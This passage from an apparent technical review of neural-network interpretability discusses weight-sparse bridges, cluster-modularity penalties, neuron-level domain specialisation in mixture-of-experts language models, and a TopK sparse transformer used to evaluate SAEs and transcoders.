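$$\Delta h=s\,(a'-a)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. In one test, they changed a channel that represents the type of quotation mark. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker.

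These results show that a channel in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that matters in the dense one, but not that the dense model calculates its answer with the same circuit. A dense model with a different mechanism could still use that direction to store the type of mark. Testing the mechanism would require changing several steps of the sparse circuit and checking that each change has the expected effect on the next step in the dense model. Gao and colleagues call the work on bridges preliminary.

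### Training for clusters

Gao and colleagues limited the number of connections but not how they are grouped. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, did the opposite. They divide the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix into $k$ clusters and measure the share of its squared weights that connect neurons in the same cluster:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{ij}W_{ij}^2\,\delta_{g_ig_j}}{\sum_{ij}W_{ij}^2}.$$

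As in the formula for $Q$, $\delta_{g_ig_j}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. Unlike the n-cut, $C$ is easy to build into gradient descent, because it doesn't need a clustering algorithm once the clusters are fixed. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}-\lambda C,$$

so that a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on modularity. The researchers mostly used four clusters of equal size and assigned neurons to them arbitrarily. Starting from clusters found by an algorithm gave no lasting advantage.

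With random weights and equal clusters, $C$ would be about $1/k$. In the language model Pythia-70M, the algorithm's best four clusters scored 0.24, slightly below the baseline of 0.25. A small image classifier scored 0.6 with two clusters, against a baseline of 0.5. Unequal clusters can explain such a difference, because random weights score $0.72^2+0.28^2\approx0.6$ if one cluster contains 72 percent of the neurons on each side.

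After two rounds of fine-tuning with the new loss, Pythia-70M scored 0.97 with four clusters. The score squares the weights, so it can be close to 1 even when many small weights remain between clusters. With four equal clusters, there are three times as many weights between clusters as inside them, and at this score a typical weight between clusters is still about 11 percent as large as one inside. If the two kinds of weight are otherwise similarly distributed, about a quarter of the total absolute weight is still between clusters.

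#### Smaller circuits without specialisation

Golechha and colleagues then used automated pruning to find a circuit for each class of image in CIFAR-10. The circuits in an ordinary network contained 61 percent more parameters on average than those in a clustered one. They found a similar difference for handwritten digits, but did not try the test on language models because the pruning takes too long.

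Circuits can shrink in this way even if no cluster has a distinct function. Suppose recognising each class uses eight neurons in each of two layers, two from each of four clusters. In a densely connected network, these neurons have $8\times8=64$ links between the layers. If links exist only inside clusters, there are $4\times2\times2=16$. The circuit then has a quarter as many links, although every cluster still helps recognise every class.

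This can't be the whole explanation, though. Golechha and colleagues count only 1,024 connections between clusters in a network with about 271,000 parameters. A 64-by-64 layer in four equal clusters would have 3,072, but that is still about 1 percent of the total. Most of the reduction in circuit size must therefore come from layers that the penalty doesn't touch, and it isn't clear why those layers changed. A useful control would penalise the same number of weights scattered at random through the layer. If circuits shrank just as much, sparsity rather than modularity would be the cause.

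The researchers tested for specialisation by switching off one cluster at a time, or all but one. In the image classifier, some clusters mattered mainly for certain classes, and one was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But arbitrary groups of neurons in the ordinary network specialised just as much. In a version of Gemma fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialised with or without the penalty, and the clustered model performed worse. For GPT-2, the researchers interpret the same ablation in two incompatible ways, so the result isn't evidence for or against specialisation.

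Golechha and colleagues fully clustered all the weight matrices of a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, with no loss of accuracy. The frequencies in its embeddings suggest that it still used the same algorithm as an ordinary network. This may help explain why function didn't follow structure, since the penalty apparently rearranged the weights without changing the computation.

The results agree with those of Béna and Goodman, whose densely connected modules also specialised only weakly. The penalty applies to one matrix at a time, so later layers can mix what an earlier one kept apart unless the clusters line up from one layer to the next. Golechha and colleagues point out that their method could align the clusters across layers, and suggest that specialisation may exist at a finer or coarser level than they tested.

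### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models have an architecture that looks modular from the start. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

$$y=\sum_e p^e\sum_i a_i^e\,w_i^e,$$

where $p^e$ is the weight that the router gives to expert $e$ (zero if it isn't picked), $a_i^e$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in that expert, and $w_i^e$ is the vector that the neuron writes.

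An expert isn't a module by this report's definition. All the neurons in one layer work in parallel, so two neurons in the same expert don't affect each other any more than two neurons in different experts do. The only difference is that neurons in the same expert are turned on or off together. The experts could still have separate functions, but researchers disagree about whether they do. Some find that certain experts are used more for certain subjects, while others find that routing depends mostly on which token is being routed.

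Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at neurons instead of whole experts. In six models, they scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight:

$$I_i^e=\lVert w_i^e\rVert\sqrt{\sum_t\big(p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\big)^2}.$$

The texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and computer code. For each domain, they selected the highest-scoring neurons on one half of the texts. They compared these with the neurons selected on the other half, and with those selected for other domains:

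| Neurons selected | Chance overlap | Same domain | Different domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 51–68% | 8–13% |
| 6.25% | 6.25% | 58–74% | 15–24% |

The ranges cover the six models. Overlap here means the share of one set that also belongs to the other. If it were measured as Jaccard overlap, the figures in the first row would be about 34 to 52 percent and 4 to 7 percent.

The contrast is larger than the one Han and colleagues found in ordinary models, but the test was easier. Zhou and colleagues compared two samples from the same collection of texts, whereas Han and colleagues compared different tasks from the same domain. Overlap also depended on the format of the texts. When the subject stayed the same but the format changed from multiple-choice questions to free writing, the average overlap was only 35 percent, compared with 61 to 67 percent when both stayed the same. Some of the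 neurons selected for a domain may therefore reflect the format of its texts more than their subject.

#### Whether experts match domains

A neuron's score is zero whenever the router doesn't pick its expert. So if the router sends mathematics to certain experts, the neurons selected for mathematics will come from those experts, regardless of what the neurons compute. To check how much of the overlap this explains, Zhou and colleagues kept the number of neurons selected in each expert but picked the neurons at random. The real overlap within a domain was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than with random picks, so the same neurons inside the experts are repeatedly important.

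Experts match domains only partly. When 1 percent of neurons were selected for each domain, the top tenth of experts contained 53 to 84 percent of them. To rule out experts that are simply important for every domain, Zhou and colleagues also looked at neurons selected for only one domain. For each domain, 13 to 23 percent of experts had significantly more of these neurons than expected, and those experts together contained 66 to 83 percent of the neurons selected only for that domain.

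These experts were also used more for their own domain, by 26 percentage points in Qwen3 but less than 4 in Qwen1.5. Across all experts, the correlation between having many of a domain's neurons and being preferred for that domain was 0.37 to 0.67. Correcting the scores for how often each expert is used reduced it to between 0.16 and 0.38. An expert typically contains neurons for several domains, with a bias towards some of them. This explains why earlier researchers found preferences for certain subjects but no clear boundaries.

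Pruning gives some causal evidence. Zhou and colleagues scored the expert neurons in Qwen3 and removed the lowest-scoring half. With scores based on eleven domains, the pruned model solved only 4 percent of the problems in MBPP, a test of short programming tasks. With scores based on only the five domains that involve writing out an answer, it solved 67 percent. The choice of neurons clearly matters, although removing half of them also does general damage.

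Zhou and colleagues also followed two models, OLMoE and OpenMoE, through pre-training. Between successive checkpoints, the ranking of experts by importance stayed fairly stable, while the ranking of neurons changed more. From the first checkpoint to the last, the correlation between neuron rankings was only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE. After 20 billion tokens, the neurons for a domain already overlapped more with each other than with those of other domains, though individual neurons continued to change roles.

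To learn whether the architecture causes specialisation, we would need to apply the same measure to a dense model trained on the same data. We would also need to know how strongly an expert in one layer affects those in later layers. Experts write to the same residual stream, so choosing them separately doesn't make their effects independent.

### A transformer with known features

Tests on ordinary models have a basic problem: nobody knows what the correct features are. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model in which the parts of each MLP's computation are known. It has five layers and learned from simple children's stories. Each MLP computes

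$$\text{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\max(0,V_{\text{in}}x)\big),$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the others to zero. In the main model, each layer has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active on any token. The output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, just as an SAE or a transcoder assumes.

This is activation sparsity, since most of the weights are nonzero, and it is much cheaper than weight sparsity. A dense model with an eighth as many MLP neurons predicted text equally well. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and sparsities and fitted the formula

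$$\mathcal L\approx1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the prediction error and $M$ is the number of neurons per residual stream dimension. By this formula, reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the error the same. The largest models in the fit are still tiny, so it's uncertain whether the trade-off would be as good in a useful language model.

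The neurons scored 0.87 for automatic interpretability, against 0.61 in the dense model with the same error and 0.67 in a dense model of the same width. For 15 of 16 prompts, the researchers found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that assigned the right word at least 95 percent of the probability the full model did. The median circuit had 12 neurons. But only 40 of the model's 40,960 MLP neurons can be active at each token, so small circuits are not surprising. Some circuits were also incomplete. For a sentence that ends in "mirror", three neurons were enough to reproduce the prediction, but removing them lowered the word's probability by only 10 percent.

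#### Recovering the neurons

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer and checked whether they found its neurons. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, so the correct solution was available to them. For each neuron, the researchers found the latent most similar to the vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. For comparison, the best match among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.24.

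The SAE did poorly even though its assumptions were exactly right and it reconstructed the layer's output with only about 4 percent error. This confirms, in a network trained on real text instead of synthetic data, that good reconstruction doesn't imply correct features. Korznikov and colleagues think an SAE can reconstruct a vector from whatever directions are convenient, while a transcoder must also learn which inputs activate each latent. The transcoder still did better when they allowed four or sixteen active latents and when they used two other designs. Its similarities were 0.56 to 0.72, against 0.37 to 0.47 for the SAE.

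The test probably favours transcoders, because this MLP has almost the same form as a transcoder. Ordinary MLPs are not sparse in this way, and in Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a transcoder got most of the layer's local dependencies wrong. The known neurons also may not be the right features. The layer does use them, but a neuron could still combine two concepts, and automatic interpretability scores are a weak check on this.

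#### From sparse neurons to dense ones

In a final experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, with an error of about 8 percent. They measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, when a given sparse neuron was active. For each sparse neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 percent of this activity. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of each dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron, for example, combined sparse neurons for parts of the body, for verbs after "they" and for expressions of time.

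The weights had a similar structure. If we average the weight vectors of the sparse neurons that a dense neuron combines, the average has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the dense neuron's own weights, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled version. The superposition hypothesis predicts this. The result also means that a dense layer can compute nearly the same function as one with very sparse activations, so densely connected neurons in an ordinary model don't rule out a sparse description in another basis.

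Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to end up in the same dense neurons. This could also explain why related tasks overlap. When two tasks appear in similar texts, training may pack their features into the same neurons, even if the features have different functions.
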